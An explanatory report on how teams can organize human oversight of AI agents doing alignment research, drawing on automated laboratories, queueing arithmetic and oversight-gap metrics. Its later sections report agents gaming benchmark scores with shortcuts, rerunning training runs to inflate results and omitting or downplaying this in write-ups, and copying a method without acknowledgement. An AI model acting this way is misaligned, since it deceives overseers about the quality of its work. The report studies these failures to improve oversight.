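# Organizing the oversight of AI agents that do alignment research: lessons from automated laboratories

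## Background: research agents, automated laboratories and the work of checking

Alignment research develops ways to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and to test whether they do. AI agents now do a growing share of this work. They propose methods, write code, run experiments and report the results faster than people can read their output. Organizing their oversight means deciding which results a person checks, how closely, and who is responsible when a result is wrong. Hospitals, drug companies and chemistry groups had to make similar decisions when they automated their laboratories, and their practice is the nearest thing to a precedent.

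### Alignment research and research agents

Alignment is about an AI system's motives. As Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* points out, an aligned system can still be too incapable to do what its user wants, and a system that faithfully runs a phishing campaign for a scammer is aligned with the scammer. Work on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users who are wrong, is a good example of alignment research. A researcher might suspect that chatbots become sycophantic because they are trained on the ratings of people who liked agreeable answers. She writes new training examples in which the assistant corrects the user, retrains the model on them, and tests it on a few hundred questions in which the user has already stated a wrong answer. If the model now agrees with the wrong answers less often and has not become worse at other things, the method looks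 promising.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a study on its Alignment Science Blog in which AI agents searched for training methods to counter ten such failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best method outperformed experienced researchers' ideas and still worked on a model 4.5 times larger.

A chatbot mostly answers questions. An agent, as Johnston, Holtz and colleagues describe it in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, takes on a task with many steps and uses outside tools, inspects files and runs commands to get it done. A research agent is an agent that does this for research, anywhere from the first idea to the written report. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, set such agents an open problem: how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. The problem stands in for a future in which people must supervise systems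 more capable than themselves. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 each had a workspace, a forum shared with the other copies, access to a server that scored attempts, and a deliberately vague starting direction. From there each agent proposed an idea, ran the experiment, looked at the score and tried again. The score was the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

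PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here "teacher" is the weak model's performance, "student" is the strong model's performance after learning from that teacher, and "ceiling" is the strong model's performance at full capability. Suppose the teacher gets 60% of questions right and the ceiling is 80%. A PGR of 0.23 then puts the student at 64.6%, and a PGR of 0.97 puts it at 79.4%. Both PGR values come from Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, in which two human researchers spent seven days on four of the most promising known methods and reached 0.23. After five more days and a combined 800 hours of work, the agents reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. The Decoder also reported that the gains vanished in production, so the high score had not led to a useful result.

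### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

A server can score a PGR because everyone agrees on what counts as a better number. Much of alignment research lacks such clear agreement. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria of success on which experts agree. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may differ over it. Fuzzy tasks can still be easy to check. Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, for example, though few could write down the rule they use. A hard-to-supervise task is a fuzzy task on which human judgement is systematically flawed, so more reviewers or more time may not help much.

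The sycophancy study includes tasks across the whole range. Checking whether the training code does what its author meant is crisp. Judging whether three hundred invented questions resemble people's actual conversations with the model is fuzzy. Determining whether a better score means that the model has stopped flattering its users, or only that it has learned what such tests look like, is probably hard to supervise, and it is also what a reader of the study most wants to know. Even tasks that look crisp require judgement. Bowkis and colleagues note that an agent that probes a model for bad behavior has to choose which behaviors to look for, how to build the test situation, how to interpret what happened and how to present it.

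Verification means establishing that a result is correct and that it supports the claim made from it. This takes work even in mathematics, where correctness is clearly defined. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a batch of mathematical results from an internal model, many of them with formal versions of the proofs. The next day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the company withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and it revised fourteen others. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* reports that when scientists used agents to update aging research programs, much of their own work shifted from writing code to verifying results.

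A team has a verification bottleneck when its results arrive faster than people can properly check them. For example, if agents deliver 12 reports a day and reviewers can properly read 10, then after ten working days either 20 reports are unread or the reviewers have started to skim.

### How far automation has come

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures. *Research acceleration* (2026), which it released in September, reports that by mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the total time people worked. OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

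OpenAI's November report gave more detail on how often the agents succeed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. According to The Rundown AI, running time had meanwhile climbed to 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher. The same Rundown AI article reports that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading a task means completing most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the index relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

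An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent's running time, so these figures don't measure how much sound research the agents produced. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the August figure into 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day, spread over many agents at once. An hour that an agent spends on a mistake adds as much to that total as an hour that leads to a finding.

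The 46% is more informative, but it covers only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, and OpenAI cautions that those choices may have changed between March and October. It is also an average over very different jobs, from monitoring training runs (79%) to writing the code that serves models (25%). For the September report, OpenAI judged success with an AI classifier, counted only tasks for which it could find a true outcome, and left out the uncertain ones. It updated the method for November, but any success rate of this sort will tend to favor crisp work, whose outcome somebody can establish. Both figures also cover OpenAI's research as a whole, so they are weak evidence about alignment research in particular.

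People also remained more involved than one would guess from the headline numbers. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before the September report had needed at least one human intervention, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Agents have done worse on open-ended questions. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the main questions of two unpublished AI papers. The papers' original authors reviewed the agents' versions and rejected both. Two papers are a very small sample, but the reviewers knew the subject as well as anyone could.

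### Three kinds of automated laboratory

A clinical laboratory tests blood and other samples for doctors. A track carries barcoded tubes to analyzers, and a large hospital produces thousands of results a day. Staff regularly run control samples, whose correct values are known, alongside the patients' samples. If a control reads wrong, they hold the results and look for the fault. Most sizable laboratories also use "autoverification", in which software releases a result without human review if it passes fixed rules. For a potassium reading, the rules might require that the value is plausible, that it has not jumped since the patient's last test, and that the analyzer has not detected burst red cells, which leak potassium and raise the reading. A technologist reviews any result that fails.

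In high-throughput drug screening, robots test a library of compounds, often several hundred thousand, against one biological target, such as an enzyme involved in a disease. The tests run on plastic plates with 384 or 1,536 wells. Some wells on each plate are controls, which contain either a substance known to block the target or no such substance, and staff discard the plate if the two sets of controls do not differ clearly. Most compounds have no effect, and many apparent hits are false, for instance because the compound itself glows under the detector. Chemists therefore test the hits again and then measure them by a different method. The robots do not choose the experiments. *What is missing in autonomous discovery* (Maffettone, Friederich and colleagues, 2023) describes high-throughput experiments as ones that human experts often design in full, or fix before the campaign begins.

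A self-driving laboratory goes a step further, with software choosing the next experiment and machines carrying it out. *Autonomous Chemical Experiments* (Seifrid, Pollice and colleagues, 2022) describes this work as a cycle of design, make, test and analyze. One of its examples is a joint project with the drug company Merck. The chemists wanted a reaction that joins two molecular fragments into a product with one shape, called E, rather than another, called Z, in which the same groups of atoms are arranged differently around a double bond. The shape depends on a helper molecule attached to the catalyst.

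- Design: two planning algorithms pick the helper molecule and the conditions for a batch of eight reactions.
- Make: a robotic platform runs the eight reactions.
- Test: an instrument separates each mixture into its components and measures the yield of E and Z.
- Analyze: the software feeds the measurements back to the algorithms, which use them to pick the next eight.

The laboratory ran 192 reactions this way in four days, about four times the usual pace, and greatly improved the yield of E relative to Z. People had chosen the reaction and the goal. A research agent often has more freedom, since it may also choose the method, write the analysis and argue for a conclusion.

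### Why compare them, and where the comparison fails

Like an alignment team, these laboratories produce too many results for skilled people to examine one by one. Over many years, and in medicine with patients at risk, their staff worked out which results a person must see, how to notice when an instrument has drifted, and when to repeat a measurement before anyone relies on it. Teams with research agents have good reason to build on that experience. People's jobs also seem likely to change in similar ways. Seifrid and colleagues expect automation to free chemists to form hypotheses, design campaigns and interpret data, and The Rundown AI expects AI researchers to spend more of their time setting goals and checking results.

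The comparison has serious weaknesses, though. Perhaps the worst is that developers train agents to win approval, partly through human ratings. A blood analyzer is not rewarded for readings that technologists like, and a faulty one does not act to conceal the fault. Bowkis and colleagues argue that where raters judge agents' work badly, the errors that survive will be the ones reviewers tend to miss. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety group Redwood Research, told Transformer that reinforcement learning, which trains models by repeating whatever earned a reward, also discourages them from pointing out problems in their own work.

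Copies of an agent also have the same weights and training, so they are prone to correlated errors, which tend to occur together because they have a common cause. Twelve reports from twelve copies may therefore be less independent than they look. Laboratories have a milder version of this problem. A bad lot of reagent spoils every sample it touches, but a control sample will usually reveal it, and staff can use the lot number to find the results they need to recall. With agents, some shared causes are easy to identify, such as a technique used in two studies, but others remain unknown.

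Measurement is also often harder in alignment research than in laboratories. Laboratories often use substitutes too: Seifrid and colleagues could test their candidate laser materials only in solution, although what matters in the end is how a material behaves as a solid film. But somebody can eventually make the film and measure it, and the group has an algorithm that corrects easy measurements by learning from more demanding ones. Alignment researchers often have no such demanding measurement to learn from, because nobody can safely put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does. They must rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and probes of the model's internal activity, and combine them into an overall safety assessment, which is a judgement, drawn from all the evidence, of how likely the model is to be dangerously misaligned.

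Little has been written about how to organize people around agents that do alignment research. Bowkis and colleagues list the basic experiment as future work. Researchers would give non-experts and agents research problems with known answers, vary the team structure and review method, and see which arrangements reproduce the correct results. The alignment researchers Transformer asked knew of no public benchmark for whether a model is fit to do safety research independently, and of no agreement on what "good enough" would mean. Much of the case for any particular way of organizing oversight therefore rests on an analogy with laboratories, which is weakest for the tasks that are hardest to supervise.

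## Finding the stage where checking falls behind

Research goes through many steps before anyone acts on it, and checking can fall behind at any of them. Hiring more people to read finished reports helps a team little if its mistakes are in code that nobody reads. The team therefore needs to find the step where checking falls behind, which it can do mostly by counting.

### Mapping the pipeline

Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ already provides a decent list of the steps. It sorts the work of a frontier AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and rates each task from 0 to 5 by how much current systems automate it. OpenAI used these categories to sort what its agents wrote between January and August 2026. In January, most of this output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, with noticeable growth in technical help and the monitoring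 of runs.

The work can conveniently be split into seven stages for checking: choosing questions, design, code, runs, analysis, write-up and decision. At each stage, the team records how many items arrive per day, how many get a proper check, and how long an item waits.

Take an invented alignment team with the workload from the earlier example, 12 reports a day against a capacity of 10. Thirty working days after the agents reached that pace, the team's map might look like this:

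| Stage | Question for the checker | Arrivals per day | Proper checks per day | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions | Is the question worth the computing time? | 13 proposals | 13 | 1 hour |
| Design | Could the experiment answer the question? | 13 plans | 13 | 3 hours |
| Code | Does the code do what the plan describes? | 40 changes | 15 | None |
| Runs | Did the run finish with the intended settings? | 60 runs | 60, by script | Minutes |
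| Analysis | Do the figures follow from the runs? | 12 analyses | 12 | 2 hours |
| Write-up | Does the evidence support the claim? | 12 reports | 10 | 6 days |
| Decision | Should the team act on the result? | 10 reports | 10 | 1 hour |

The write-up stage has an obvious problem, a backlog of 60 reports that would take six days to read and is growing every day. The code stage may be worse. Twenty-five changes a day go into use without a proper check, and because they don't wait for one, no queue forms. This stage would look like the team's best if judged only by waiting times. The decision stage appears to be keeping up, partly because the reviewers can send it at most ten reports a day. If the team fixes its review problem, the decision-makers may be the next to fall behind.

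These counts depend heavily on what the team accepts as a proper check, so the team should write down its definition beforehand. For a report, it might require the reviewer to trace the main number back to the run that produced it and to read some of the raw outputs. Without such a rule, reviewers under pressure will start to skim. The number of recorded checks will then rise to 12 a day, and the map will no longer show the bottleneck even though the errors are still in the reports.

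The map also needs regular updating, because a queue for human help can shrink a great deal within months. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. OpenAI reports that attendance declined during 2026 as agents got good at this kind of troubleshooting, and that one team has stopped holding sessions entirely. Meanwhile, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. Agents may not explain all of that increase, since OpenAI's computing power had also grown, but whatever the cause, there were more results to interpret.

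### The queue in front of the reviewers

Suppose for a moment that the team's agents deliver only 8 reports a day. With capacity for 10, one might expect that no report would ever have to wait. In practice reports arrive at irregular moments and some take much longer to read than others, so a few busy hours produce a line that takes a while to clear. If arrivals are random, reading times vary widely and all reports join one shared queue, the mean time from a report's arrival to the end of its review is

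W = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

To derive this standard result, let L be the average number of reports ahead of a new one, including the one being read. Each of these takes an average of 1/capacity of a day to read, as does the new report, so W = (L + 1) / capacity. L is also the average number of reports in the system, which equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each report stays, so L = arrivals × W. Substituting this into the first equation and solving for W gives the formula.

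At 8 arrivals a day, W is half a day, and on average four reports are waiting or under review. At 9.5 arrivals, W is two days and the average is 19 reports. The agents' output has risen by less than a fifth, but the delay has quadrupled. At 12 arrivals, the formula no longer applies, and the backlog grows by two reports a day until the team intervenes. After sixty working days it reaches 120 reports, and a new report will wait twelve days for a reader.

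So a team shouldn't try to keep its reviewers fully busy, even though unused review time looks like waste to a manager. At 8 arrivals a day, the free fifth of the reviewers' time keeps the delay down to half a day.

The real delays are probably longer than these. The formula treats the reviewers as a single very fast reader. If they are five people who each need half a day per report, the mean time at 8 arrivals a day is about 0.8 days, though the difference matters less close to capacity. The formula also assumes a shared queue, and this assumption matters more. If each of the five keeps a separate pile, with capacity for 2 reports a day and 1.6 arriving, the formula gives 2.5 days. Teams easily drift into separate piles because only one person knows enough about, say, probes of a model's internal activity to review that kind of work. Agents may also deliver their reports in bunches, since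 copies that start together in the evening tend to finish together, and bunched reports wait longer.

### How checking limits speed

Slow checking also puts a ceiling on how much agents can speed up a project. Suppose checking takes 20% of a project's time and agents make everything else ten times faster. The other 80% shrinks to 8%, so the project takes 28% of its former time:

speed-up = 1 / (0.20 + 0.80/10) = 1 / 0.28 ≈ 3.6

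Even if everything else took no time, the 20% would remain, so the project could never go more than five times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

After the tenfold improvement, checking takes up 71% of the project's time, so halving the checking time helps more than making the agents another ten times faster. Making the agents' part a hundred times faster instead of ten raises the overall speed-up from 3.6 to 4.8. Halving the checking time while keeping the agents' part ten times faster raises it to 5.6, above the old ceiling.

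Figures from Anthropic loosely fit this pattern. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI. The Rundown AI reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, put the progress of Anthropic's models on benchmarks of clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. These three numbers measure different things, and a shortage of computing power could account for some of the decline from one to the next. Still, if some steps had barely sped up, the gains should shrink toward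 the finished product in roughly this way.

Review is likely to be one of those steps. Anthropic warns that human review will become the bottleneck if people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it, and The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that this has already happened at Anthropic. That is unsurprising, because an engineer who used to spend an eighth of the week reading code would need the whole week to read eight times as much with the same care.

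Thomas Kwa makes a similar argument about code. If the rest of the work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise output only up to a fixed multiple. For example, if the rest used to take half of people's time and every piece of code still needs its usual share, output can at most double. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's model, and an eightfold increase doesn't fit the strict version of it. Perhaps much of the new code needs less attention, such as the long-deferred cleanup that Anthropic's engineers now give to Claude, or perhaps it needs as much attention as before and doesn't get it. The difference matters a good deal for oversight, but counting merged code can't show which explanation is right.

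### More automation, more small tasks

The calculation above assumes that the time for checking stays the same, but in laboratories automation has sometimes increased it. Ribeiro, Meckin, Balmer and colleagues used interviews, a survey and observation of daily practice to study synthetic biology, a field in which scientists redesign organisms and now rely on robots and digital tools for much of the work. *The digitalisation paradox of everyday scientific labour* (2023) reports that "mundane knowledge work", such as checking data, sharing it and putting it into standard formats, persisted and shaped both the scientists' hours and their responsibilities. The researchers describe "amplification" and "diversification" of this work, which roughly means that the scientists had more of these tasks and more kinds of them. In *When AI complicates our work instead of simplifying it*, Ribeiro writes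 that automation meant to free people's time can also make their work more complex and create new tasks.

A biologist who prepares six samples by hand can keep track of them in a notebook. When a robot prepares six hundred, somebody has to make a file listing the contents of every well, check it, and later match it to the readings. Research agents create similar work. Before a reviewer can judge a report, she may have to find out which version of the dataset the agent used, or why two agents give the same measurement different names.

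The invented team could therefore easily overestimate its capacity by putting it at 10 reports a day. If each reviewer loses one hour in eight to such chores, capacity falls to 8.75. With 9.5 reports arriving each day, the team would then have a backlog that keeps growing instead of a two-day delay. The comparison with biology is limited, since agents need no physical preparation and can do some of the formatting themselves. But the team should count these hours before assuming they are negligible.

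In other sciences the slow step is often the experiment itself. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) argues that agents have made ideas abundant and easy to produce, while testing them remains slow and expensive. One of its examples is a search by Gary Peltz of Stanford University for existing drugs that might treat scarring of the liver. Peltz chose two candidates, drawing on a literature review and decades of experience, and the company's agent, Co-Scientist, chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of the agent's blocked the scarring. This was a success for Co-Scientist, as Google DeepMind says, but all five candidates had looked plausible until the cell test separated them. Each further suggestion from an agent needs another such test, and the cells still take as long to grow as they did before.

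Alignment researchers don't have to wait for cells to grow, so their experiments can speed up as the agents do. But without a test as convincing as the one on liver cells, more of the checking depends on human judgement.

### The oversight gap

A count of reports is weak evidence of whether the people in charge understand the research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) offers a broader framework, which defines oversight of AI research as understanding the process and exercising informed control over it, for instance by reviewing AI systems' output for errors. "Oversight demand" is how much oversight the work needs. "Oversight capacity" is the ability to provide it, which depends on people's expertise, hours and tools. The "oversight gap" is the difference between oversight demand and the oversight people actually achieve.

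A company may achieve less oversight than it has the capacity for, because it neglects oversight or decides that it costs too much. Suppose the invented team's reviewers could read 10 reports a day but read only 7 because they are busy with a product launch. If 12 reports arrive each day, the gap is five, although the team is short of capacity for only two. Hiring more reviewers would be an odd response, at least until the launch is over. Demand for oversight rises with the number of reports, but also when agents make more errors or more depends on each decision. One report used to decide whether to release a model may therefore need more oversight than ten about small changes to a dataset.

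Automation can narrow the gap or widen it. Chan and colleagues point out that AI systems leave extensive logs and written reasoning, and that companies can monitor them continuously, which would be impractical and unacceptable with human colleagues. Agents also take over routine work, so researchers have more time for review. But researchers may use that time to make models more capable, which can increase the need for oversight. They may also lose the detailed knowledge of their systems that they need to spot errors.

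Companies may also decide that they need fewer researchers. A survey in OpenAI's November study asked 101 people what share of their colleagues they would give up for three months' use of the most advanced agents. The median answer was 40%, according to The Rundown AI. If the invented team lost 40% of its reviewers this way, it could read 6 reports a day instead of 10, while its agents would probably be writing more than 12.

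Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics for research automation and its effects. For a company that wants to track oversight, they consider three the most feasible to start with:

- **Researchers' time.** Time-tracking software records how many hours people spend on each activity, including oversight. If the invented team's reviewers go from 45 minutes per report to 20 while the number of approvals stays the same, they have probably begun to skim.
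- **AI's part in high-stakes decisions.** After each major decision, such as starting a large training run, a survey asks how AI was involved and how much oversight people exercised. The team could ask whether anyone had read the underlying report or only an agent's summary of it.
- **Permissions.** The company lists what AI systems may do without human approval. On the invented team, such a list would explain the 25 unread code changes a day, because it would show that agents may merge their own code.

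Companies have begun to collect some of these data. OpenAI's November report included a section on where researchers allocate their time. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measurements for the public, including how well people oversee AI agents' actions.

These metrics can show that people are paying attention, but not that their attention catches errors. Chan and colleagues suggest two ways to find out. A company can instruct an AI system to sabotage research in a closed test environment and see how often its safeguards notice. It can also label each piece of AI-generated work with the level of oversight it received and later count the defects at each level. They expect the second method to take more effort than any other oversight metric they recommend to companies, but it tracks the gap directly. Reviewers tend to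 look hardest at work they already distrust, so closely read reports could turn out to have more defects than skimmed ones, even if close reading works well. Choosing some reports for close reading at random avoids this problem.

### Closing the gap

The formula gives a rough way to compare remedies for the invented team. For a mean time of one day, capacity has to exceed arrivals by one report a day. The team could get there by hiring enough reviewers to add 30% more capacity, by having its agents prepare better reports that take 23% less time to read, by having software settle 3 of every 12 reports, or by limiting the agents to 9 reports a day.

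In each case the team must also deal with the 60 reports waiting for review. If reviewers check one more report a day than the agents deliver, clearing this backlog would take about 60 working days. They could clear it in six days if the agents delivered nothing new during that time. The team could also close some old reports unread, as long as it labels them unchecked and nobody relies on them.

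Hiring more reviewers is the simplest remedy, and for fuzzy work it may be the safest. But reviewers with the right expertise are scarce and take time to train, while the agents' output can grow very quickly. The median OpenAI researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day at list prices in mid-August and, according to The Rundown AI, $2,400 a day by October. Spending is a poor guide to the number of reports, but no team can expand its staff nearly that fast. Hiring also wouldn't help much with hard-to-supervise tasks.

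Google DeepMind similarly argues for expanding the capacity to test ideas in other sciences. It wants governments to invest in public laboratories, open them to more researchers, and fund automated laboratories. It concedes that automated laboratories are expensive, suit only some fields and are at an early stage. For an alignment team, the closest equivalent is probably to reserve computing time for repeating experiments, so that reviewers don't have to compete with the agents for it.

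Better-prepared reports take less time to check. The team can require every report to begin with its main claim, link each number to the run behind it, include the results of any controls, and list what the agent tried and abandoned. A script can return incomplete reports before a person sees them. Length matters too. Vivek Natarajan, who helps lead work on Co-Scientist, warns that a single invented claim on page ten can invalidate an entire output. Agents trained to win approval may write reports that are quick to read but merely persuasive, so the requirements should make claims easier to test, which a nicer summary doesn't do.

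At Anthropic, a Claude reviewer reads every proposed change to the codebase and looks for bugs and security flaws. The company examined past incidents on claude.ai and found that this reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind them before they reached users. This is encouraging, because skilled engineers had missed all of those bugs, but the reviewer would still have missed about two thirds of them. The rate of false alarms also matters, because someone has to investigate each one.

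Automated checking can shorten the queue by sending faulty work back early. In Aletheia, Google DeepMind's system for mathematics, a verifier checks each proof and returns the flawed ones for revision. Software can also approve a result without a person reading it, but that is safe only if the team keeps auditing a sample of what it approves. Both uses suit crisp tasks better than fuzzy ones. If the software only adds comments to a report that a person must still read in full, the reviewer may end up with more to read. A checker that is a copy of the model that did the work may well make the same mistakes.

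The team can limit the agents' output today, without hiring or building anything, by using a pull system, in which a new piece of work starts only when the next stage has room for it. Dodge, Kieffer and Repenning argue for such systems in *Breaking Logjams in Knowledge Work* (2018), using the example of overloaded work at the Broad Institute, a genomics research center. On the invented team, an agent would begin a new study only when a review slot opened. Somebody would then have to decide which study should get the slot, a decision the team can avoid as long as the agents are free to start every study.

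A limit per person does not cap the total when the number of people can grow. Suppose a website where scientists post their papers gets more submissions than its moderators can handle, so it limits each author to two papers a month. The most prolific authors will post less, but total submissions can still rise if enough new authors join.

A research team can avoid this weakness because it controls all of its agents. It could limit the whole team to nine reports a day, however many agents were running. If the limit were instead one report a day for each agent, the queue would return when somebody started more agents. The agents could use the freed time to repeat their own experiments before submitting reports, and the team could raise the limit whenever its reviewers had shown they could properly read more.

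## Deciding which research tasks to hand to agents

The hypothetical team could reduce its backlog by having software settle 3 of every 12 reports, but this is safe only if the team knows which three. It faces the same choice earlier, when it decides which tasks agents may do alone, which they may do if a person reads the result, and which people should keep for themselves. Epoch AI's task list is a decent starting inventory, but its ratings cover only how automated each task is, and an agent can be very quick at work that nobody can check.

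### Three questions for each task

A whole project is usually too big for a single decision about whether to hand it to agents. The sycophancy study described earlier contains training code, invented test questions and a conclusion about the model, and these need different treatment. So the team should first split a project into pieces that each end in something a person could accept or reject, and then ask three questions about each piece.

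- **Can success be measured?** The team should be able to write down a test before the work starts, and a script should be able to apply it. The agent must not be able to change the test. "The new code gives the same output as the old code on these 500 inputs" qualifies, and "the questions are realistic" doesn't.
- **Can a person tell a good answer from a bad one?** The team can find out by trial. It takes twenty old results, five of which it knows to be wrong, and gives them to two reviewers who haven't seen them before. If both reviewers find most of the five and pass most of the others, people can judge this kind of work. If they disagree a lot, or agree and are wrong, the team shouldn't rely on their approval.
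- **What happens if an error passes?** This depends on how many later results will build on this one, how soon somebody would notice, and whether the team could undo the damage. A mislabeled chart costs an afternoon. A flaw in the software that monitors the agents could hide other flaws for months.

The answers lead to roughly these arrangements:

| Success measurable? | Reviewers can tell? | If an error passes | Arrangement |
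|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes or no | Cheap to undo | Agents work alone and people audit a sample |
| Yes | Yes | Costly | Agents do the work, and a person inspects method and result before anyone uses it |
| Yes | No | Costly | Nobody uses the result until a separate test agrees with the first |
| No | Yes | Cheap or costly | Agents draft and a person judges each draft |
| No | No | Cheap or costly | People decide, and agents only supply material |

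### A task with a score

Wen and colleagues gave their agents the problem of weak-to-strong training, which is about as measurable as alignment research gets. Anthropic says it chose the problem for that reason. A strong model with four billion parameters learns which answers are good from a weak teacher, a chat model with half a billion. The teacher is sometimes wrong, and ideally the strong model learns the skill without copying the mistakes. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the gap between the teacher's performance and the strong model's ceiling that the strong model closes.

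The nine agents reached 0.97, far above the two researchers' 0.23, but they had much more time. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days put in 112 hours, while the agents put in 800. However, an agent-hour cost only $22, including the computing for training, so a team could easily afford the extra hours.

Anthropic's instructions to the agents also affected their results. Without different starting directions, the agents all soon settled on similar ideas and reached a little under three times the human score. They did much better when each got its own vague hint, such as to reweight the training data. A prescribed workflow (ideas, then a plan, then code) badly hurt their progress. Without one, they tested an idea in a small experiment before committing to a large one. For this kind of task, then, it seems best to set a strict test and let the agents choose their methods.

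The agents developed their methods on chat data. Anthropic then tested the best two on mathematics and coding, which the agents had not seen. The best method scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, which was still double the human baseline. The runner-up scored 0.75 in mathematics but made coding performance worse. On Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system, the best method produced no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic fairly cautions that it tried only one idea there and scored it in a simple way, but it also says that agents tend to exploit opportunities specific to their models and datasets. A PGR measures how well a method works on one pair of models and one kind of data. To learn whether it works elsewhere, the team needs a held-out test, which the agents never see while they work.

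Some agents raised their scores without solving the problem. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics question was usually correct, so it skipped the teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. Another, which was supposed to predict whether a piece of code was right, ran the code against some tests and read off the result. These methods might be good engineering elsewhere, but they were worthless here because the teacher stands in for people who must supervise a system whose answers they can't look up. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries. The scores alone would not have exposed them, and Anthropic recommends that people inspect agents' methods as well as their results.

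Besides proposing research directions, people picked a problem that a server could score, built the server, chose the held-out data and discarded results obtained by cheating. Most of that work went into making the result believable, and without it the 0.97 would mean very little. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, commented that proposing research directions was the only meaningful role left to a human in this work, which seems too strong.

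### Two tests of less defined work

Epoch AI ran a test that also produces a numerical score but is far more open-ended. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had to invent a new technique for the later stages of training a language model. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Human researchers had published it too recently for either model to have seen it.

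On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But its method slowed training, and when Epoch AI compared scores after similar training times, Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models made their results look better than this by repeating nearly identical training runs. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. The trick works on any noisy score. If a useless method's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be 1.5 points too high on average. Even with a numerical score, researchers therefore had to check every result to see whether the gain was real and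 the idea new.

Later models, which had probably seen the human technique in their training data, did better but still fell short of it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with an unacknowledged partial copy of the technique. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and dropped it after several bad experiments. Agents can apparently fail at this task even when they know a good answer.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the study mentioned earlier, tested agents on research tasks that had no score. The agents worked on the same questions as two unpublished papers without seeing the findings, a method Kirgis and colleagues call "shadow evaluation". The researchers who wrote those papers graded the agents' versions as they would conference submissions. They rejected both, giving them a 2 and a 1 on a six-point scale.

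The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without help and proposed directions close to those the original researchers had taken. They then tested these ideas on small datasets they had hand-picked or made up, and concluded that the ideas had failed. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of their $3,000 for model use unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use it.

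The agents also sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and the reviewers never recommended acceptance. The reviewers raised many of the problems that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. These results suggest that a team could let AI reviewers send back bad drafts well before it lets them approve good ones. The evidence is thin, though, because both papers were bad, and a reviewer that rejects everything would have the same record on them.

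Other reasons for caution are that the graders knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. When one of the two studies was repeated with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, nearly all the failures recurred, so the software around the model probably did not cause them. AI as Normal Technology acknowledges that its writers, who co-led the study, are known for a particular position in the debate over self-improving AI. The co-authors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or got stuck on an early conclusion.

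Kirgis and colleagues chose such unusual graders because ordinary peer review is a poor measure of quality. The AI conference NeurIPS has twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review. A team should therefore not assume that its reviewers can tell good work from bad just because they are experts in the field.

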